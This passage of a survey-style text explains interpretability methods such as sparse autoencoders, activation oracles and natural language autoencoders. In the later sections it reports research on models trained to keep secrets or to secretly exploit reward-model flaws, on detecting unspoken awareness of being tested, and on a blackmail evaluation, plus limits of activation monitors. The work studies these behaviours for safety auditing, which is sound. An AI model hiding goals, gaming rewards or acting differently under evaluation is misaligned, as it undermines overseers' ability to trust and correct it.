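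Suppose a layer has two units, and three image crops have the activations (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). The directions (2, 1) and (1, 3) are enough to rebuild all three activations, because the third is the sum of the first two. If the first crop shows stripes and the second shows grass, the third probably shows both. The calculation gives the directions and how much of each is in a crop, but a person still has to look at the crops to name the concepts.

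To judge whether the directions found are enough, researchers measure completeness, the share of the model's behaviour that one can recover from them. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, treat discovery as a round trip. An encoder turns activations into amounts of each concept, and a decoder turns those amounts back into activations. They prove that

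$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g \times \text{RE}$$

RE, the reconstruction error, is the typical distance between the real and rebuilt activations. FE, the fidelity error, is how much the output typically changes when the rest of the network runs on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones. MCE, the model completeness error, is the smallest error any formula could achieve using only the concept amounts. $L_g$ is the most the output can change per unit of change in the activations.

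In the example, let the zebra score be the first activation plus twice the second. The third crop scores 3 + 8 = 11, of which the stripes direction contributes 4 and the grass direction 7. If an explanation leaves out grass, the rebuilt activations are (2, 1), a distance of 3.16 from the real ones. $L_g$ is 2.24 here, so the score can be off by at most 7.07, and the actual error is 7. When many layers follow the concepts, $L_g$ can be much larger, which weakens the guarantee.

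Kůr and colleagues also show that the contributions add up exactly to the rebuilt output if the path from concepts to output is linear, as it is in this example.

These guarantees hold for any choice of directions, so they aren't evidence that the directions are meaningful. The two original units would also rebuild all three crops perfectly, since (3, 4) is 3 of one unit and 4 of the other. That explanation is complete but reveals nothing new. Similarly, random vectors could make a post-hoc bottleneck model accurate without being meaningful.

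Akash and colleagues therefore also tested whether the directions affect predictions. They compared their own method, LAD, with three factorisation methods, CRAFT, ICE and FACE, on 500 classes of photographs. The insertion score measures how well adding back the most important concepts restores a prediction, and the deletion score measures how much removing them worsens it.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Concepts have names |
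|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | No |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | No |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | No |
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | Yes |

With all four methods, at least 97% of the network's predictions stay the same when it runs on the rebuilt activations, but the deletion scores differ greatly. Methods can therefore reconstruct activations well and still give very different accounts of which concepts a prediction depends on.

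The unnamed directions can also be hard to label consistently. In pictures of electric guitars, the same direction might highlight the body in one image and the fretboard in another. LAD makes the labels more consistent by starting with names. A language model lists 25 things that might appear in pictures of the class, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, maps where each one appears. LAD fixes these maps as $U$ and learns only $W$, so it cannot find anything outside the list. The labels can also be wrong. If CLIP mistakes the strings for the "maple neck", LAD may find a direction that matters a great deal but give it the wrong name, and the two scores would not reveal the error because they test only the direction.

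### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely studied discovery method for language models is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is based on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, so that one unit takes part in many features. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rebuilds each activation from only a few. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective, which training makes as small as possible:

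$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\Big], \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector, $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_j$ is how much of that direction the activation contains. (A small constant term is left out.) The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the amounts $z_j$, weighted by $\lambda$.

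Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE could use 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third. Both options reproduce the activation exactly, but the amounts add up to 2.8 for the first option and 2 for the second, so training favours the single direction. If (0.6, 0.8) stands for "striped", the SAE has separated out a concept that neither unit represents alone.

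People or models then have to work out what each direction stands for. Usually a language model reads the texts that activate the direction most and writes a short label. Researchers then test whether the label predicts which other texts will activate the direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training objective doesn't reward readable directions, and that the usual test can't distinguish a label for what a direction does from a label for something that only occurs alongside it.

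### Do learned directions beat random ones?

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active directions.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions for every input, found 99.9%. The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as they seem to be in real networks. All four types then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them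 among the most common.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with ones whose dictionary directions could not move far from random starting points during training. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs did nearly as well.

| Test | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
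| Accuracy of labels at predicting activation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single direction at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second row, one language model wrote a label from up to 15 texts, and another used the label to guess which of 100 new texts activated the direction. Half of the new texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The handicapped SAEs also had directions with labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". In one example from the last test, the researchers swapped parts of the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

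The handicapped directions are less random than they sound, however. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large could raise its cosine similarity with a feature from 0 to 0.6. Two random directions in this model's activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still align these directions with features much more closely than chance would.

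Completely fixed random directions did worse on some tests. The share of variance explained by one SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing single facts fell to around 0.6. But the accuracy of the best single direction hardly changed. Among 73,728 directions, some will match almost any concept by chance, so high accuracy on that test is weak evidence that an SAE has learned any concepts.

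Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs. TopK's success in the simpler artificial case supports this reading, because it shows that SAEs can recover true directions under favourable conditions. The results show that high scores on these tests are not enough to establish that a normal SAE's directions are right, but they leave open whether those directions are right.

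### Are SAEs still useful?

Several studies in 2025 found SAEs disappointing in practice. Korznikov and colleagues cite one by Kantamneni and others, which used SAE directions for probing and found they generalised poorly across tasks. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly. The team had earlier published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks.

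One reply is that a comparison with probes tests SAEs on a job nobody needs them for, since probes have a large advantage when labelled examples exist. SAEs may still be worth using when nobody knows which concept to look for. Research on SAEs has continued, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool" while introducing a new version.

Other researchers are trying to repair specific faults. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction stays active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. In small SAEs for the language model GPT-2, rare directions stayed active 65% of the time. In larger SAEs with more directions active at once, the rate for rare directions fell to 58.5%. Common directions stayed active more than 95% of the time in both.

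The main cause was the number of directions allowed to be active at once. Raising it from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but made rare directions 14.8 percentage points less likely to stay active when the text was reworded. Many of them are only just strong enough to be among the active directions, so a small change can push them out. A modified training method recovered 8.8 points without noticeably harming reconstruction. Some of the lost directions may represent particular words rather than meanings, and those should switch off when the wording changes.

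Even a stable direction with an accurate label may have little effect on the model's output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2's activations for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some directions responded very strongly to a particular name. Yet after Munigety removed 15 of them at once, the model still gave the right name for 98% of the sentences. Directions that responded more selectively also tended to have less effect on the answer (the correlation was −0.56). In this case, the labels accurately described when the directions were active but mostly didn't explain the model's answers.

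### Asking another model

An activation oracle replaces the dictionary and its labels with a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, feed the activations directly into the oracle's own calculation. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each of these the oracle's activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

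where $v$ is the activation under study. This adds the direction of $v$, scaled to the length of $h$. The oracle then answers an ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another, models followed hidden instructions encoded in the prompt, and the oracle identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52%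 for the best earlier method of that kind. Methods that used only the models' text did at least as well on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

An oracle could give good answers just by reconstructing the text that produced the activations. The hidden word rules this out, because it never appears in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also ruled it out by training models on facts about 100 fictional people, then giving the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%. These oracles were evidently reading something the models had learned, though not very reliably.

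Activation oracles also give an answer even when they have little evidence for it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the hidden-word game and found that they were right between 17% and 65% of the time. The confidence they reported when asked gave no useful information. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about the same hidden word, "blue".

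Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better. For those two answers, the agreement was 75% and 10%. Choosing from a list of 20 possible words worked better still, and more than doubled one oracle's accuracy. But someone has to write the list, so using one no longer discovers a concept from scratch.

The same problem limits Concept Lens, a method that separates proposing a phrase from checking it. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, start with single words that seem to fit an activation, such as "black", and have the model complete them, for example as "black hole". They then compute a direction for each phrase and measure how well it matches the activation. The method was much better at recognising the right phrase than at proposing it. In a test on five models, the complete method ranked the right phrase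 in its top ten for 23% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model and the version of the method. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, this rose to 80% to 99%.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need questions or a list of candidates. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser (AV), turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the loss

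$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\Big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h$ is the activation and $z$ is the text. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for texts from which the reconstructor gets closer to $h$. In the finished NLAs, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point in a text. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. Translating the finished explanations into French or rewording them made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in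 their ordinary meaning, not in a hidden code.

NLA explanations have led to some discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. Russian came up in the explanations long before the reply began, and even before the user's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

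They also tested some explanations by changing them. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a carrot and "grab it", the NLA text at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, rebuilt activations from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead.

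In another test, AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They had then taught it to exploit these flaws secretly. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

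The NLA sometimes named the Oxford study, although its own training texts didn't mention it. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had that model's knowledge of the study. The name may have come from the activation or from this existing knowledge. Which one it was matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but much more to someone who wants to know what the model was using at that moment.

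### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage does not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for nearby words. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

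They also deleted individual claims and measured the effect on reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. All of these checks concerned claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself, but there is no similar record for checking claims about what the model is planning or expecting.

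A 2026 Alignment Forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, raises doubts about whether training for reconstruction makes explanations sensible. An explanation counts as implausible if, for example, it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. Training raised plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7% in NLAs that started with implausible explanations, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in those that started with plausible ones. This conflicts with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that explanations became more informative during training, and the result may not hold for larger models. If it does, much of what makes an explanation sound reasonable comes from the summaries used at the start.

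### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object more generally that successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine an NLA describing an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second could be false or missing without making the reconstruction any worse.

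The loan model's hidden unit shows the problem. Suppose an explanation reads, "This applicant has an income below 40 and a debt above 10, and that is why the lender refuses." The second half is false, because the lender would have refused even without the unit. Reconstruction would still be perfect, because a reconstructor that read the first half would correctly set the unit to 1.

The rabbit experiment seems to answer this objection, because changing the explanation changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the researchers learned what this activation does only by observing the model afterwards. The evidence came from the intervention, so a good reconstruction score alone would not have been enough. This seems right, but it is an argument for testing explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues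 also recommend treating NLA explanations as hypotheses to check by other means.

Such checks are hardest where people most want to use NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. They read explanations for 50 words in each reply and counted the reply if any explanation referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never openly mentioned a test. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, and pushing the activations towards a "being tested" direction raised it.

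Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use. But the same results would appear if the activations recorded only that a prompt looked artificial or followed the format of a benchmark. The model might have no belief about being tested, and the verbaliser or the reader might have supplied the word "belief". The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that the model represents some difference between tests and real use than they are for any particular description of that difference.

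### Use in practice

Despite these problems, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of testing when Anthropic checks future models before release. This fits a wider change at the company, whose interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work and now gives priority to research that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). That research includes monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words.

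Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations, because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning may miss more. However, an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading everything with one would take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

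A monitor that reads only a sample can miss even what a model writes openly. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The NLA detected this less often than simply reading the replies did. This was partly due to sampling, but even the explanations for words right next to the model's statement didn't mention a test. When an NLA explanation mentions a problem, investigators can check it, but the absence of such an explanation is weak evidence that there is no problem, so an NLA would make a poor main defence.

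## Where do the three kinds overlap, and why do classifications disagree?

A twin system uses feature weights to choose which past cases to show, and ACE groups pieces of images to find concepts, so neither fits neatly into one of the three kinds. Methods are also hard to place in published classifications. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that they often put the same method under different headings.

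| Method | Headings in different classifications |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanation; example-based explanation |
| TCAV | Concept model; meta-explanation (one that combines other explanations) |
| LIME | Surrogate model; explanation by simplification; feature importance |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based; based on local perturbations |

Some of these disagreements are only about words. "Explanation by simplification", for example, is another name for using a surrogate. Others arise because the headings describe different properties of a method. A counterfactual is local because it concerns one output, and example-based because it consists of a case. The two headings conflict only if the classification allows just one per method.

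Speith identifies four ways of building a classification:

- By functioning, meaning how a method gets information out of the model, such as by altering inputs or using gradients.
- By result, such as a list of important features, a surrogate or an example.
- By several separate dimensions, such as whether a method is local or global and whether it works on every type of model.
- By a mixture of these, usually with simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side.

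The mixture causes the most trouble because its headings look like alternatives, yet LIME could plausibly go under all four. Speith proposes keeping the separate dimensions, adding functioning and result to them, and allowing more than one entry in each. LIME would then be classified as local, as working by altering inputs, and as producing both a surrogate and a feature attribution. Adding dimensions helps only up to a point, since one proposal that Speith reviews has more than 30 and no longer gives an overview.

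Separate dimensions don't end every disagreement either. Speith lists both counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance, though counterfactuals use the model's own inputs and TCAV uses features that people define. This puts counterfactuals under a third heading, which isn't obviously better than the other two. The counterfactual "You would have been approved with a debt of 9" identifies an input worth changing, but it doesn't measure how much debt mattered compared with income.

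### Attributions made from counterfactuals

A set of counterfactuals can provide such a measure. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, start from two questions about an input's value. Is it necessary for the output, so that changing it alone can change the result? And is it sufficient, so that the result stays the same whatever happens to the other inputs? Few inputs pass either test completely, so they use proportions:

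$$\alpha = \Pr(x_j \text{ is a cause of } y^* \mid x_j = a,\; y = y^*), \qquad \beta = \Pr(y = y^* \mid x_j \leftarrow a)$$

Here $y^*$ is the model's output, $a$ is the value of input $j$, and the arrow means that someone sets the input to that value. The first proportion measures necessity and the second measures sufficiency.

Both are easy to work out for the refused applicant, who has an income of 38 and a debt of 12, if incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and debts from 0 to 30. In the table, an input counts as a cause if changing it alone would reverse the refusal.

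| Input | Necessity: share of other values that would bring approval | Sufficiency: share of cases refused with this value fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 38 | 60% | 70% |
| Debt of 12 | 30% | 40% |

Income ranks first on both measures. The Shapley values calculated earlier put debt slightly ahead of income, at −19 against −17, because they divide up a difference in score from one particular baseline.

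Mothilal and colleagues estimate these proportions with counterfactual searches. To test necessity, they let the search change only one feature and count how often it succeeds. To test sufficiency, they fix that feature and let the search change everything else. They applied both tests to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 cases from each of three data sets on income and credit.

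On German credit data with 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Changing the remaining 17 features nearly always produced a counterfactual. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since a search with 17 features to change has many more options than a search with one, so the sufficiency results are more informative. On two of the data sets, holding a top feature fixed hardly ever stopped the search from finding a counterfactual, so its sufficiency was close to zero. The exception was a set of loans that included the lending company's grade, which already summarised the borrower's credit. Changing LIME's top feature, usually this grade, was nearly always enough to get one counterfactual. But even the grade had a sufficiency below 20% with DiCE, a search method that looks for varied counterfactuals.

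Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into attributions by counting how often each feature changed. On the German data, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th became the top two for 98% of cases. Mothilal and colleagues say the rankings differ because counterfactuals focus on necessity, while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency.

This seems a little too simple for Shapley values. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a result consistent with it, in which each term in the Shapley formula measures how far an input suffices once a particular set of other inputs is in place. For the applicant's income, the terms are −12 with the baseline's debt and −22 with the applicant's own. But −22 also measures necessity, because the score would recover by 22 if only the income changed back. A Shapley value therefore mixes sufficiency and necessity,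 and someone who needs to know about one of them should test it separately.

### Attributions that pass through concepts

A saliency map shows where in an image a network found something important, but not what it found. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, try to show both at once. Their method, CRP, extends an older attribution method that starts with the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit shares what it receives among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions:

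$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received, $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to unit $j$.

In the loan network, the refused applicant's score of 4 is the sum of 38 from income, −24 from debt and −10 from the hidden unit. The older method passes all three amounts back and adds them up for each input, so the totals don't show the hidden unit's part separately. CRP can block every path except the one through the hidden unit, which leaves only the 10-point deduction. In an image network, CRP does this for one channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places) at a time, producing a separate map and total for each.

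The channels still need names, so CRP includes a method for choosing example images, called RelMax. The usual practice is to show the images that activate a channel most. RelMax shows those where the channel contributed most to the prediction, which may be different images. For a picture of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, Achtibat and colleagues used the examples to name channels "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", and the "dots" channel contributed most. They describe these names as their own subjective reading.

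The choice of examples mattered in a study of a network that recognised safes partly by a watermark on the photographs. The images that most activated the relevant channels suggested that these channels detected white strokes. The images RelMax selected showed that the network used the channels mainly for written characters. One of the channels also helped the network recognise mops, whistles and can openers, whose pictures often had similar watermarks. The same channel had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or a spider's web, so deleting it could have damaged other predictions.

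CRP therefore produces an attribution, a concept and a set of examples, which depend on one another. The attribution identifies the channel, and the examples help people name it. In a user study, people had to judge from explanations whether a black border around an image had affected a prediction. With CRP, they recognised 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, they recognised 75% and 53%, and with integrated gradients they did about as well as guessing. Participants nevertheless rated CRP's explanations the least clear of the five methods tested.

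### Counterfactuals made of concepts

Changing individual pixels until a classifier changes its output rarely produces a counterfactual that anyone can interpret. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, change concepts instead. In one of their examples, a network classified a zebra as an African hunting dog. Their method searches for concepts whose addition or removal would correct the mistake.

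The search takes place in the network's activations and uses concept vectors like those in TCAV. With $b(x)$ for the activations in one layer and $t$ for the rest of the network, it solves

$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(y,\; t(b(x) + w\tilde{C})\big) + \alpha\lvert w\rvert_1 + \beta\lvert w\rvert_2$$

The rows of $\tilde{C}$ are the concept vectors, and $w$ contains the amount of each concept to add. The first term is small when the network gives the correct class $y$. The other two terms keep the changes small and limit the number of concepts changed.

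Suppose the layer has two units, the "striped" vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the zebra score is the first activation plus twice the second. A zebra image with activations (1, 1) scores 3 for "zebra" and 4 for "hunting dog". Adding the "striped" vector once raises the zebra score by 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and leaves the hunting dog score unchanged, so adding slightly more than 0.45 of the vector corrects the mistake. The explanation would then be that the stripes were too faint.

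Abid and colleagues also prevent the search from adding a concept that the image already contains, or more of a concept than the most extreme example in the data has. To test the method, they trained networks with known faults, such as one whose training images showed dogs only in snow. They report that the method could identify the false association from a single misclassified image.

The result is a counterfactual in the sense that a nearby point gets a different output. But that point is a set of activations that perhaps no photograph would produce. Showing that the network would have recognised a more clearly striped zebra requires finding or making such a picture and running the network on it. Any faults in the concept vectors also carry over to the explanation.

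### Examples of parts

An earlier case can be a useful example even if only part of it is relevant. Part-prototype networks, for instance, classify a bird by comparing regions of its picture with typical heads, wings and bellies from the training images. These networks usually need special layers and retraining, but Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, obtain the prototypes from a network that is already trained.

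The network's last step has a list of weights $v$ for each class, which it multiplies by the activations to get the class score. Tan and colleagues split this list into a few prototypes that add up to it exactly:

$$v = \tilde{p}_1 + \tilde{p}_2 + \dots + \tilde{p}_k$$

The method first uses the same kind of factorisation as CRAFT to find recurring patterns in the activations for one class. It then scales these patterns to come as close as possible to $v$. A few patterns can rarely reproduce hundreds of weights exactly, so the method divides the remainder among the prototypes.

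Suppose the weights for "oriole" are (4, 3, 1), and the two patterns found are (1, 0, 0) for heads and (0, 1, 0) for wings. Scaling them by 4 and 3 leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1). Splitting the remainder equally gives the prototypes (4, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5), which add up to the original weights, so the network's predictions don't change. Giving the whole remainder to the head would also preserve the predictions, so an exact total doesn't show that either prototype represents only what its pictures suggest. Tan and colleagues recognise this problem and divide the remainder so that each share highlights roughly the same image regions as the pattern it joins. This makes the pictures more consistent, but there is still no separate part for the third weight.

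Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, raise a more basic doubt about treating a class's weights as a prototype. The weights show which side of a boundary the class lies on, not what its typical members look like. On a data set of 200 bird species, the average cosine similarity between a class's weights and its images' activations was 0.51, compared with 0.93 when they replaced the weights with the class's average activations. Prototypes that add up to the weights may therefore differ noticeably from any typical bird.

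Boubekki and Clemmensen's own method groups activations into clusters and uses the centres as prototypes. It produces an attribution map, the training patches nearest to each centre, and a map of which cluster each image region belongs to. The predictions come from counting clusters, so they can differ from the original network's. On the bird images, the original network was right 79.1% of the time and the cluster version 75.2%. A version that also used earlier layers gave more detailed maps, but its accuracy fell to 52.8%. Both versions are surrogates, even though they leave the network's earlier layers unchanged.

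### A stand-in made of learned features

Anthropic's attribution graphs combine a surrogate with discovered concepts. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace parts of a language model with a large set of learned features. These resemble the directions in a sparse autoencoder, except that they are trained to reproduce what a layer does to its input. For a given prompt, the graph traces how the active features affected one another and the answer. In the companion study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

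In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original for only about half of the prompts. To explain a particular answer, the researchers add error terms for what the features fail to reproduce, and they take the original's attention patterns as given. The adjusted version then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the error terms have no interpretation, and the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to certain words. As with other surrogates, the match alone is weak evidence about the mechanism. The California experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers made that change in the original model.

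### The same calculation, different information

Methods combine so easily partly because many of them do the same calculations. Zhang and colleagues compare methods that attribute a model's behavior to its inputs, to its training data, and to its components, such as units or layers. Different research communities developed these methods, but the methods rely on the same techniques.

| Technique | Inputs | Training data | Components |
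|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter one thing | Occlusion | Leave out a case and retrain | Causal tracing |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Follow gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Yeh and colleagues describe a similar correspondence for concepts. Attribution methods can be applied to concepts by treating them as the model's inputs. TCAV then corresponds to the gradient, and ConceptSHAP to Shapley values. CaCE, which compares outputs with a concept present and absent, corresponds to removing one input. Yeh and colleagues add that clusters of important training examples can be associated with concepts, and that a counterfactual can identify which concept to change, so concepts can be combined with the other forms of explanation.

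Zhang and colleagues suggest using the shared techniques to fill gaps in the table of methods, for example by using second derivatives for components, as influence functions do for training data. They also point out that all three types of attribution take a lot of computation and can vary from one run to the next, so a solution for one may help the others. They acknowledge the opposing view that the fields have done well separately and may continue to do so. They also acknowledge that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, don't fit their scheme.

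But the same technique can be used to answer different questions, even when the numbers are identical. Suppose the lender switches off the loan model's hidden unit, and the refused applicant's score rises from 4 to 14. Now suppose the lender instead deletes the record of one past borrower and retrains the model, which lowers its income threshold from 40 to 38. The applicant's income is no longer below the threshold, so the score also rises to 14. Both removals raise the score by 10 points, but a developer can use the first to find which part of the model made the deduction, while the lender can use the second to find which record caused the deduction to apply to this applicant and check that record for errors.

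Zhang and colleagues agree that the three types provide "different and complementary information". They describe a model whose feature attributions show no reliance on sensitive information, while component attribution reveals units that encode biased patterns. Showing that the model uses these patterns would require a further test, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

Their three types also don't match the three kinds of explanation. Data attribution covers influential cases but not similar cases or counterfactuals. Component attribution can show that a unit matters without linking it to a concept people recognise. "Unit 274 contributed 10 points" becomes a concept-based explanation only when someone has established what unit 274 responds to.

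### What explains, and what is explained

Räz proposes a way to make such differences explicit, which is to name both what an explanation is about and what it draws on. Räz distinguishes several parts of machine learning, including the training data $D$, the model $M$, the function $F$ from inputs to outputs that the model computes, and the optimisation procedure $O$ that trained it. An explanation of one output $\hat{y}$ that draws on the model then has the type

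$$M \rightarrow \hat{y}$$

Saliency maps are of this type. If someone can only query a model with new data $D'$, the type is $\{D', F\} \rightarrow F$. Räz discusses only a few methods, but the scheme extends naturally to other methods.

| Method | Draws on | Explains |
|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate | $D'$, $F$ | $F$ |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | $D'$, $F$ | $\hat{y}$ |
| Counterfactual found by queries | $D'$, $F$ | $\hat{y}$ |
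| Saliency map | $M$ | $\hat{y}$ |
| Influence function | $D$, $M$ | $\hat{y}$ |
| MAGIC | $D$, $M$, $O$ | $\hat{y}$ |
| TCAV | $D'$ (pictures of a concept), $M$ | $F$, for one class |
| Probe, sparse autoencoder | $D'$, $M$ | $M$ |

The middle column shows what access each method requires. A lender that bought its model from another company can use LIME but not MAGIC, which needs the whole training procedure. The two columns together also support Räz's point that applicants may want only an explanation of the output, but the best one may still draw on the model and its training. Räz is replying to the common claim that applicants don't care about a model's inner workings.

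LIME and counterfactual searches have the same type, although LIME returns a list of weights and a counterfactual search returns a case. Räz accepts that the type doesn't determine which form an explanation takes, just as we can know that a mathematical function takes two numbers and returns one without knowing which function it is. We can narrow the options further by stating a contrast, for example by asking why the applicant got a refusal and not an approval.

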